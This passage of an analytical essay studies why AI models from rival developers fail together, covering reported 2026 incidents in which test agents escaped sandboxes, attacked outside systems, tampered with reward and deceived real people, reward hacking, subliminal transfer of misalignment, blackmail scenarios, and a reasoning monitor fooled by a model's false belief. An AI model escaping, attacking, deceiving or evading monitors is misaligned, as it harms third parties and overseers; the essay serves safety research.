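In the most direct experiment on this, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which a model could cheat. In simulations with simulated victims, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model did not misbehave to the same degree before this training. Architecture can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both versions. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the sole cause of the incidents, but the experiment isolates the effect of this training, which can't be done from the incidents alone.

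The set-up around the model also matters. OpenAI tested how often a model attacks infrastructure during this kind of exercise, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone on to the internet if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were off limits.

An earlier case is also evidence against architecture as the main cause. In 2016, before Google published the transformer, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to win races, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there instead of finishing the race. It scored about 20% more than human players on average. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack links to this work as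 an early instance of reward hacking. A small game-playing network and a frontier language model have little in common except that both learned from a reward that didn't quite match what people wanted.

Architecture may still matter, because all the recent agents were probably transformers and nobody has compared them with an equally capable agent of another design. But the evidence we have points to training, harnesses and suppliers. If that is right, a company with an unusual architecture should still take a rival's reward-hacking failure seriously as long as both train on automatically scored tasks. Shared architecture would also explain less of the quick spread of warnings in 2026, and similar training and similar logs would explain much of it. In the Irregular case, the warning spread through the supplier that had caused the trouble.

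### Distancing through differencing

People often dismiss another organisation's accident because their own organisation seems different. Richard Cook and David Woods, who studied accidents in medicine and industry, named this "distancing through differencing" in 2006. They describe a chemical fire in a high-technology factory. Staff knew of an earlier fire at another of the company's plants, but had drawn no lesson from it because the machines and the people were different. Even after the second fire, workers on another shift in the same area blamed it on their colleagues' poorer skills. There are always some differences to point to, and they are usually real, but it is a mistake to point to them without also asking which conditions the two places share.

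After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, Western companies and officials stressed how it differed from Western reactors. It was an RBMK, a Soviet type that uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to cool the fuel. At low power, extra steam in the cooling water could sharply speed up the reaction, whereas in most Western reactors it slows the reaction down. The RBMK also lacked the full containment building that Western plants had. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that its rules needed no immediate change.

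They were right about the physics, but the operators at Chernobyl had also switched off safety systems and pressed on with a poorly planned test after a long delay. Operators could make both mistakes at a reactor without graphite. The industry acknowledged this in 1989, when nuclear operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to inspect each other's plants and exchange incident reports.

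A shared design doesn't guarantee learning either. The Soviet Union had its own warnings about the RBMK reactor before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 damaged fuel in an RBMK, and tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. The designers knew about this fault but hadn't corrected it by 1986, and the operators at Chernobyl didn't know how dangerous it was. Their reactor was almost the same as the ones where these problems had appeared, so secrecy and weak follow-up did more harm than any difference in design.

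Anthropic's post of 30 July contains a clear example of differencing, even though the company had just taken OpenAI's disclosure seriously enough to search its own records. In the post, Anthropic called its incidents "otherwise quite different" from OpenAI's. It wrote that it had found them through its own review; that its models had used an open connection, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to get out; that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (roughly, of the model's goals and judgement); and that its newest model had stopped when it realised the target was real.

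The first two differences still stand, but further study undermined the others. Anthropic's researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as misaligned and says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the model believed. The internal model that had stopped continued its attack in most re-runs, so stopping may have been luck. Anthropic deserves credit for re-examining its more comfortable first explanation and publishing the correction.

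A shared paradigm removes the easiest excuse, that the other company's system works on different principles, but it leaves room for another, that other companies' models have failed in the same way. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the company's model had exploited a vulnerability "in a manner similar to previously-reported instances" at other companies. The comparison was probably accurate and may have made the disclosure easier, but it can also make a failure sound routine. Irregular went further and argued that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because most frontier models would have found the target easy to exploit. If most frontier models will attack an easy target without authorisation, that is a reason for more concern.

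### What shared tests can miss

Common tests help rivals recognise the same fault, but relying on them can also lead everyone to overlook the same thing, as happened in the incidents of 2026. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of its models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic says that its security work before July had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". AISI caught its case through general network monitoring, and was not monitoring the test itself as it ran. All three had accepted less supervision for the most dangerous exercises they ran. AISI adds that open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice in the field, so comparing practices beforehand might only have reassured everyone.

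Anthropic's pre-release tests had the same weakness. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its rules, but they now do. If other companies copy the new test, they will catch this failure but still be unprepared for one that looks different. Developers may also train their models until they pass a well-known test, after which a good score is weak evidence of how the models behave elsewhere.

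Monitoring raises the same problem, because both companies rely heavily on AI systems that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic tested a new monitor of this general kind on its three main incidents and found that it would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had reasoned that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A separate system that can block actions before they happen caught the behaviour reliably. If every company had relied only on the first kind of monitor, the same bad argument could have got past every company's monitoring.

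AISI's tests were useful partly because they differed from Irregular's. AISI allowed internet access from the start, and Mythos 5 sent deceptive messages to real people, which AISI says it had never seen a model do before. Anthropic's July search would not have found these messages, because it looked for models that had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off.

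## How often different models fail together, and why

In the incidents of 2026, agents from several companies failed in similar ways, but there were too few incidents to show how often two models fail on the same case. Researchers mostly measure this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Hundreds of models have answered the same questions, so anyone with the records can see which ones several models got wrong.

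Models from different companies share more mistakes than chance would produce. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from similarities between the models and how much from questions that are hard for any system. Building a different kind of system should help rival programmes avoid shared mistakes if the models are too alike, but it may not if the questions are simply hard.

### What to count

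The simplest measure is agreement when both models are wrong. Take every question that models A and B both missed, and count how often they gave the same wrong answer. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that chose among those at random would agree a third of the time. With ten options they would agree only a ninth of the time. To compare tests, researchers often correct for chance:

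$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the two models always agree.

Agreement of this kind shows whether the mistakes match, but not how often both models are wrong at once. Two models could give the same wrong answer on the only question they both miss, and each could get right everything else that the other gets wrong. The usual measure of joint failure is the correlation between their errors (ρ), which is 0 if knowing that one model failed tells us nothing about the other. If each model is wrong on 10% of questions and the errors are independent, both fail on 1%. With a correlation of 0.46, which is typical of the models below, both fail about five times as often:

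$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) = 0.01 + 0.46 \times 0.09 \approx 0.051$$

Someone who uses several models in the hope that at least one will be right needs a different figure, the all-wrong rate, which is the share of questions that every model in the group gets wrong. No vote or selection among the models' answers can succeed on those questions. For groups of three or more, the correlations between pairs don't determine this rate, as these two made-up tests of models A, B and C show.

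| | Models that fail in test 1 | Models that fail in test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | none | A, B and C |
| Question 2 | A and B | A |
| Question 3 | A and C | B |
| Question 4 | B and C | C |
| Errors per model | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Joint errors per pair | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| All three wrong | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) uses these proportions in a proof. In both tests, each model fails on half the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter, so every pair looks independent. However, at least one model answers every question correctly in test 1, while all the models fail together on a quarter of the questions in test 2.

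### How closely the mistakes match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares a large number of model pairs, using records from two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face data cover 349 open-weight models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The data from HELM, Stanford University's leaderboard, cover 71 models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 14,042 questions with four options each.

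When two models on Hugging Face were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected by chance. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%. After correcting for chance, the levels of agreement were similar, at about 0.34 on Hugging Face and 0.40 on HELM. All pairs of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on HELM agreed more often than expected by chance.

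One pair of models on HELM stood out. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, or all but about four in 3,000. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which was probably developed from the other, agreed on 97% of their joint errors. The Google and Writer result is hard to explain without a hidden connection or a mistake in the records. Comparing errors could therefore be an easy way to detect when two supposedly separate products share a source.

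Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to a pair's agreement when the other features stay the same.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not measured |
| Both models well above average in accuracy | +0.050 | +0.136 |

The last row adds up their terms for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average (roughly the top sixth). On HELM, accuracy adds about six times as much as having the same maker. So strong models from rival companies may share more of their mistakes than a strong and a weak model from the same company.

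Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025, in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure adjusts for each model's accuracy and uses the probabilities each model gives every option, so it captures near-misses as well as final answers. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Part of this trend may have a less worrying explanation. Both leaderboards draw on MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, and Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in the original version contain some kind of error. When the official answer is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the right one, and the leaderboard will record a shared mistake. A model that scores 85% misses only 15% of the questions, so faulty questions could make up a large part of its recorded errors, but a much smaller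 part for a model that scores 50%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that better models may tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to being right.

They also tried a more realistic task, in which 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. Where human ratings were available, the models' differences from them had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. The researchers then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were surely poor candidates whom every employer should reject, so 20% is an upper limit on the harm from shared errors. But the simulation shows that decisions can be far from independent even when they come from many models.

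### What "architecture" means in the Hugging Face data

In the data, a model's architecture is the name of the software class that loads it, such as "LlamaForCausalLM" or "Qwen2ForCausalLM". Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models therefore count as different architectures, although all of them are transformers. This means the term for architecture isn't direct evidence on whether a shared technical paradigm makes models fail alike.

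The label also groups models for reasons that have little to do with network design. More than a hundred of the 349 models are labelled Qwen2, and most of those are adaptations of a few Alibaba models by hobbyists and small companies. They share trained parameters as well as a design, and the shared parameters alone would lead to shared mistakes. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model is labelled Llama because its layers are arranged like those of Meta's Llama models, even though DeepSeek trained it separately. Another model labelled Llama is a Qwen model that somebody converted to the Llama format.

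The list includes only one clearly different design, a Falcon model that uses Mamba layers in place of attention. It is in 348 of the 60,726 pairs, about 0.6%. HELM also includes three of AI21's Jamba models, which combine Mamba layers with attention, but its analysis has no term for architecture. The increase of 0.076 is therefore best read as the effect of belonging to the same model family. We can't infer from it whether a system built on other principles would make different mistakes from a transformer.

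### Questions that defeat every model

Chen measured the all-wrong rate directly, on a newer and more varied group of 67 models from 21 providers. The group included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4, Qwen3.7-Max and several small open-weight models. Of 330 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set, all 67 models got 17 (5.2%) wrong.

Chen compared this with a prediction based on how often pairs of models fail together. In the simulation, each model gets a hidden score on each problem, drawn from a bell curve, and fails when the score is too low. The correlations between scores are set so that simulated pairs fail together about as often as the real pairs do. All 67 models failed on 2.3% of 400,000 simulated problems, which would be about 8 problems out of 330, compared with the 17 observed. A second kind of simulation, in which extreme scores are more likely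 to occur together, predicted 2.6%.

The gap between prediction and result grew with the size of the group. For pairs there was none, by construction. For all 67 models, the real rate was about 2.5 times what the simplest simulation predicted. Chen's explanation is that some problems defeat everyone at once. If a share π of problems does this, and each of m models fails independently on the rest with probability α, then

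$$\text{all-wrong rate} = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha^m$$

If all models fail together on 5% of problems (π), and each fails independently on 20% of the rest (α), two models both fail on 8.8% of problems, three all fail on 5.8%, and ten on almost exactly 5%. Adding more models of the same kind can't bring the rate below 5%.

The result is based on 17 problems, so it is quite uncertain. Chen's 95% interval for the all-wrong rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the method. An earlier version of the analysis used the wrong type of correlation, which made the excess look 32 times as large as predicted. Grading errors could also inflate the excess, because a wrong answer key makes every model fail together. Nine such keys would account for all of it.

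More seriously, Chen left out models made specifically for long reasoning, to keep the grading simple. The best of the 67 models tested solved 83.6% of the problems. In January 2025, DeepSeek had reported 97.3% for its reasoning model R1 on the full set of 500, or about 14 misses. If the grading was comparable, R1 must have solved at least three of the 17 problems that defeated Chen's whole group. The 5.2% therefore applies only to these models in this set-up, and reasoning at length would probably reduce it.

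Chen found the same pattern in other tests with open answers. All 67 models failed on the same 13 of 298 harder mathematics problems, and all 18 models in a smaller group failed on the same 5 of 63 difficult programming problems. Chen kept only programming problems where the grader accepted a known correct solution, so a faulty grader is a less likely explanation for those shared failures.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, each of the 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models tested. When 18 models answered the same questions without seeing the options, all 18 failed on 10 of the 79 that Chen could fully grade (12.7%). Five language models graded the answers. The rate was 3.8% if one grader's approval was enough to count an answer as correct, and 24.1% if all five had to approve. The exact rate is therefore uncertain,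 but it was above zero under every grading rule.

Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models guess at random and independently among four options, the chance that all of them answer wrongly is about one in three million. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a group of models look diverse even when none of them can solve the question. Deployed agents face open-ended tasks, where lucky guesses are rare, so the free-response results are more relevant to them.

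### Shared habits of writing

Outsiders who can't see a company's data or training can still look for signs of similarity in what its models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this for 38 models. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, about 190,000 in total.

Their method uses file compression. A compression program shortens a text by finding patterns in it. If two texts share patterns, the program can squeeze them together into less space than it needs for both separately. For texts x and y, with C standing for the compressed length, their distance is

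$$d(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

The program can also rate two texts as similar merely because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou scrambled each answer 20 times and kept only the part of the original distance that couldn't be predicted from the distances between the scrambled versions. The remainder reflects the order of the text, such as recurring phrases and ways of arranging an answer.

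They then gave the same models ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. For each pair, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one was wrong. They corrected for chance using the other 36 models' answers, which showed how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Pairs with more distinct writing patterns failed together less. The rank correlation between distinctness and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after allowing for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four.

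A correlation of this size accounts for about 5% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained, but the difference between the extremes is larger. Corrected joint failure was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and about half that, 0.086, among those with the least similar. Similarity of meaning on its own predicted almost nothing; the figures were 0.141 at one extreme and 0.139 at the other.

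The measure could help a company choose a second model to check its main one, since it needs only the models' ordinary outputs. But Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether choosing models this way improves a combined system. Their main finding also depends on the correction for scrambled text. Without it, the finding reverses, and more distant pairs fail together slightly more often. The correction is reasonable, but I would want another team to repeat the result on new models before anyone relied on it.

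### Similar models or hard questions?

All of these results depend on what one would expect if the models were independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that earlier studies set this expectation too low because they ignored how hard the questions were. Nikhil Garg also worked on the Kim study.

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each miss 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each is wrong on 30% of the test, so multiplying their error rates gives an expected 9% of questions on which both are wrong. Because most of their errors are on the hard questions, both are actually wrong on about 15%, which makes the models look correlated even though they are unrelated.

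Jo and colleagues allowed for this with a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The probability that model j gets item i right is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. The method treats every answer option as a separate item, so it can also account for wrong answers that nearly all models tend to choose.

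They applied it to the same two leaderboards, with a larger selection of Hugging Face models. Most of the apparent correlations shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models a strong positive correlation became slightly negative. On this view, much of what Kim, Goel and their colleagues measured came from the questions.

But the correction can also hide real similarity. The method estimates how hard a question is from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, it classifies the questions they miss as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the method found almost no correlation between them. It found more once they added other companies' models, which could answer some of the questions that OpenAI's models missed. Similarly, 40 simple decision-tree models that predict people's incomes looked unrelated until they added other types of model.

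Nearly all the models on both leaderboards are transformers, so a question that is hard only for transformers would look hard in general. This seriously complicates any attempt to find out whether transformers fail alike. A capable system of another design would be the best comparison, and human answers would help too. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible model of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement, so a statistical test alone can't settle the matter, and researchers have to decide what counts as a fair baseline and defend that choice.

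On Hugging Face, at least, question difficulty doesn't fully explain why models fail together. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters, which roughly matched developer and model family rather than subjects such as mathematics or reading. HELM showed no such clusters, but its models may be too similar to reveal whether they share a blind spot.

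The objection most weakens the claim that models agree far more than expected, because the 13% and 33% baselines assume that all wrong answers are equally attractive. It matters less for the finding that models from the same company or family are more alike, since every pair on a leaderboard faced essentially the same questions. Tieman and Markou allowed for tempting wrong answers but not for the difficulty of each question, so their overall levels of joint failure may be too high. The difference they found between similar and dissimilar pairs is probably more reliable. Chen's count of 17 problems needs no baseline, but all 17 could be problems that any current system would find hard.

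If a company uses a second model to catch the first one's mistakes and both fail on the same question, the mistake goes uncaught whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. A different model might solve a problem that two similar models both miss, but for a problem that is hard for every system, the company would need better tools, more time or a human expert.

### What makes the errors alike

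Shared parameters are the clearest cause. Models that started from the same trained network give nearly the same wrong answers, as the two Llama models did. The leading companies train their own models, so this affects them less than it affects smaller developers and national projects that build on someone else's open-weight model.

Shared training data is a plausible reason that the leading companies' models make the same mistakes, but there is little direct evidence. If a mistaken claim appears on thousands of web pages, every company that trains on those pages may teach it to its models. This is hard to check when companies keep their data secret, and the regressions described above do not include training data as a variable. A good experiment would train several models with the same design on separate data, and several with different designs on the same data, then compare their mistakes.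 This would be expensive with frontier models, but small models would still give useful evidence.

Training methods could have a similar effect, especially reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. But Anthropic's experiment with 80 training environments, described earlier, looked at one model at a time, so it doesn't show how often two models trained this way would fail on the same task.

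Distillation can pass on mistakes because the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. It can also pass on traits that don't appear in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't plain numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

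Cloud and colleagues also tried it with a teacher they had trained to write insecure code, which had made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output. The student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, while models trained on numbers from normal teachers almost never did.

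The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. For example, numbers from one of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models didn't reliably pass the trait to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small step towards imitating the teacher on any text also makes the student more like the teacher in general. Networks with different starting parameters store knowledge differently, so the same step doesn't have this effect.

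This suggests that hidden traits are unlikely to pass in this way between the models of two companies that train their own base models, even if both use transformers and one trains on the other's outputs. Ordinary distillation can still copy any behaviour that is visible in the text. Hidden transfer matters more within one company, where new versions often learn from older ones, and among the many developers who adapt the same open-weight model. In those cases, filtering the training data for bad content wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

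Rising capability is harder to classify as a cause. Better models may become more similar because they learn the same patterns from the same world and the same text. But better models also get the easy questions right, so a growing share of their remaining errors are on hard, ambiguous or faulty ones. This second effect would make strong models look more alike over time even if the models themselves were not becoming more similar.

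### American and Chinese models

Chen's group of models is useful for comparing rival countries because 29 of the 67 models and 8 of the 21 providers are Chinese. Every Chinese and American model in the group failed to solve the 17 mathematics problems, so even combining the models of both countries would not have produced a right answer.

Chen doesn't give separate correlations for pairs of American and Chinese models, but a smaller group of 15 models gives a rough idea. In that group, having different makers only slightly reduced the correlation between models' errors. On a mix of standard benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

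Of the 96 pairs of models from different companies, 40 consist of an American and a Chinese model. If the other 56 pairs were as closely correlated as models from the same company, these 40 would need an average correlation of about 0.36 on the standard benchmarks and 0.35 on the harder set to produce the published averages. If the other 56 were less correlated, the figure for the 40 would have to be higher. The estimate isn't exact, because only nine pairs came from the same company and question difficulty raises all of these correlations. But it makes it unlikely that American and Chinese models fail independently on these tests. Chen has released every model's graded answers, so a proper comparison would take little work.

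### From wrong answers to dangerous behaviour

Benchmark errors are a weak guide to the failures that matter most for safety. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong lacks knowledge or makes a slip, whereas an agent that breaks into another company's servers may know how to do its task honestly. Two models could share most of their factual errors and behave completely differently under pressure, or share few errors and behave alike.

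The safety tests from 2025 and 2026 give mixed evidence on whether different models fail together. Models from five companies mostly chose blackmail in Anthropic's scenario, but a single model accounted for nearly all the harmful runs in AISI's simulated networks. Neither result measures the correlation between models' failures. To measure it, researchers would have to run many models through the same large set of scenarios, repeat each scenario several times, and record which models fail in which ones. Anthropic's automated testing tool, Petri, does part of this, but it adapts each conversation to the model's replies, so two models don't face exactly the same test.

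Rare failures are especially hard to measure. Suppose two agents each cause serious harm in one scenario out of 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will cause harm in about one scenario in a million. A common weakness might make this a hundred times more likely, raising the rate to one in 10,000. A test with 1,000 scenarios would still have about a 90% chance of containing no joint failure, in which case the agents' failures would look independent.

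Researchers have repeatedly found that prompts written to defeat one model's safeguards can also work on other companies' models. Deliberate attacks may therefore reveal shared weaknesses more quickly than random tests.

Benchmark errors bear most directly on safety when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others by treating its own answers as correct. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes, and it often overrated models from the same company even more. Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models similar to themselves. A language model that monitors agents could make the same kind of mistake, and Anthropic's new monitor may have done so when it accepted Mythos 5's false reasoning. One case can't show how often this happens. A company could find out by giving its own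 and other companies' monitors transcripts in which an agent reasons its way to a false conclusion, and comparing how often each group accepts the conclusion.

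## When failing together makes disaster more likely and when less

If five rival programmes tend to fail on the same occasions, there are fewer occasions on which any of them fails. This makes disaster less likely if a single failure is enough to cause one. It makes disaster more likely if the other programmes would have served as a backup, because they are likely to fail at the same time.

### One failure or five

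Take five programmes, each with a 10% chance of failing badly over some period. The numbers are an illustration and don't estimate any real risk. In a share c of cases, one common draw decides for all five, as if they had all bought the same faulty part. In the other cases, each programme has its own draw. For n programmes that each fail with probability p:

$$P(\text{any fails}) = cp + (1-c)\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)$$

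$$P(\text{all fail}) = cp + (1-c)\,p^n$$

In this model, c is also the correlation between the failures of any two programmes.

| A disaster takes | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one failure | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| at least two failures | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| at least three failures | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| five failures | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The expected number of failures is 0.5 in every column, because correlation makes failures more likely to happen together but doesn't change how often each programme fails. Compared with independent failures, full correlation makes at least one failure about a quarter as likely and five failures ten thousand times as likely.

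In this example, correlation lowers the chance of disaster if one failure is enough to cause it, but slightly raises it if two are needed. In general, correlation lowers the chance of disaster when independent programmes would reach the required number of failures more often than a single programme fails. With ten independent programmes, the chance of at least two failures is 0.26, well above the 0.10 chance that a single programme fails, so correlation would help.

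Often there is no sharp threshold, and damage grows with the number of failures. If each failure adds the same damage, correlation doesn't change the expected total. If each additional failure adds more damage than the last, for example because emergency services can cope with one failure but not several, correlation raises the expected total. When damage equals the square of the number of failures, the expected damage in the example is 0.7 if failures are independent and 2.5 if they are fully shared.

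### Which dangers take one failure

Misuse is a fairly clear case where one failure is enough. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will give it, and can try each company's model in turn. If the models all refuse the same requests, switching to another company's model helps that person little.

Loss of control is more disputed. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the one-failure view. They also think a superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly escape human control, so for them p is close to 1 and correlation can't reduce the danger much. Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that people could use many AI systems to check one another, because systems with different training and tasks would find it hard to collude. On his view, a disaster happens only if one system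 fails and the systems meant to stop it fail too, so similarity between them is dangerous.

The disagreement is mostly about whether the remaining systems, and the people using them, could contain one that went wrong. So far they have, as when Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026. That is little evidence that they could contain a system far more capable than any of their own. I think a single failure of such a system would be enough for disaster only if it got that far ahead before anyone noticed.

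Backup services are the clearest case where failing together makes disaster more likely. A hospital that can switch from one company's model to another's loses the service only if both fail. But disaster may not require every company to fail, because two surviving companies might not have enough computing capacity to serve everyone else's customers.

Monitoring also depends on joint failure, because harm gets through when an agent misbehaves and its monitor misses it. This complicates the case where a single failure is enough for disaster, since each programme's failure rate depends on how similar its agent and monitor are. If the agent and monitor each fail 10% of the time, both fail in 1% of cases when they are independent, but in about 5% when they are as correlated as typical models are on benchmarks. Five independent programmes with independent monitors therefore have a 4.9% chance of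 at least one uncaught failure. If the five programmes instead always fail together, and each agent and monitor are as correlated as typical models, the chance is 5.1%, so the similarity within each programme cancels the benefit of similarity between programmes.

### What warnings add

The model so far leaves out learning. But a flaw is often noticeable in some minor way before it does serious harm, and other programmes can then look for it.

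Suppose a design has a dangerous flaw with probability 0.1, and each programme with the flaw has a 0.3 chance of getting a harmless early warning and fixing it. If five programmes share one design and tell each other about any warnings, the flaw survives only if none of them gets one, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7⁵, or 0.017. If they share the design but not their warnings, the probability that at least one programme is left with the flaw is 0.1 × (1 − 0.3⁵), or just under 0.10. If they use five separate designs, each programme is left with a flaw of its own with probability 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07, so the probability that at least one is left with a flaw is 1 − 0.93⁵, or 0.30.

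| | At least one programme keeps an unnoticed flaw | All five do | Expected number that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared design, full disclosure | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.08 |
| Shared design, no disclosure | 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.35 |
| Separate designs | 0.30 | under 0.00001 | 0.35 |

The first two rows have the same design, so disclosure accounts for the entire fall from 0.10 to 0.017. Disclosure also cuts the expected number of flawed programmes by about three quarters, which correlation alone can't do. It doesn't change the chance that all five fail, because in that case none of them had a warning to share.

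When one failure is enough to cause disaster, disclosure also has to lead nearly every programme to fix the flaw. Suppose that after a rival publishes a warning, each other programme has a 50% chance of finding and fixing the flaw in its own system. The chance that at least one still has the flaw falls only from 0.10 to 0.089. If each has a 90% chance of fixing it, the figure falls to 0.040. The searches that followed OpenAI's disclosure in 2026 were valuable, but on these numbers a few companies that don't search can undo most of the benefit.

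The model's assumption that flaws in separate designs have nothing in common is too strict. Reward hacking has appeared in very different networks, so some warnings from one design would apply to another, and the 0.30 figure is probably too high.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied the incentives in both situations. A public good is something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it, and the usual assumption was that its total amount is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered other rules. His example of a weakest link is a low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall on their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so everyone's protection equals the smallest contribution. Under a best-shot rule it equals the largest, as when several batteries fire at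 one incoming missile and a single hit is enough. For contributions x₁ to xₙ:

$$X_{\text{weakest link}} = \min_i x_i \qquad X_{\text{best shot}} = \max_i x_i$$

Ensuring that no AI programme fails is close to a weakest-link good, where the smallest contribution determines the outcome. Keeping at least one reliable system is close to a best-shot good, where the largest contribution does. Hirshleifer found that people tend to underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. If each resident of an island builds part of its sea wall, nobody gains by building higher than the lowest section, but nobody can leave the work to the others either. With a best-shot good, everyone is tempted to wait for someone else to provide it.

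The favourable result for weakest-link cases assumes that someone who builds a lower wall gains only the effort saved. An AI company that skimps on safety may also win customers from its rivals, which gives it another reason to be the weakest link.

*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) applies these ideas to states. Eradicating polio depends on the country that does least, since the virus can return from any place where it still circulates, whereas one capable country or a small group could deflect an asteroid for everybody. If one failed AI programme is enough for disaster, the most careful companies should help the least careful, much as rich countries pay for vaccination in poor ones. If a working backup would prevent disaster, one company or government could pay for a reliable system of a different design without waiting for the rest to agree.

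### When one company's misjudgement is enough

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem with decisions, in which several people all want what is best for everyone and each can take some step alone. If each relies on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than they should, because the most optimistic person can act even when the others would not. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner has often paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less.

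Suppose five companies are each deciding whether to release a dangerous kind of model. Its true value to the world is −1, but each company's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and a company releases the model if its estimate is above zero. Each company has a 16% chance of making that mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases the model is 58%.

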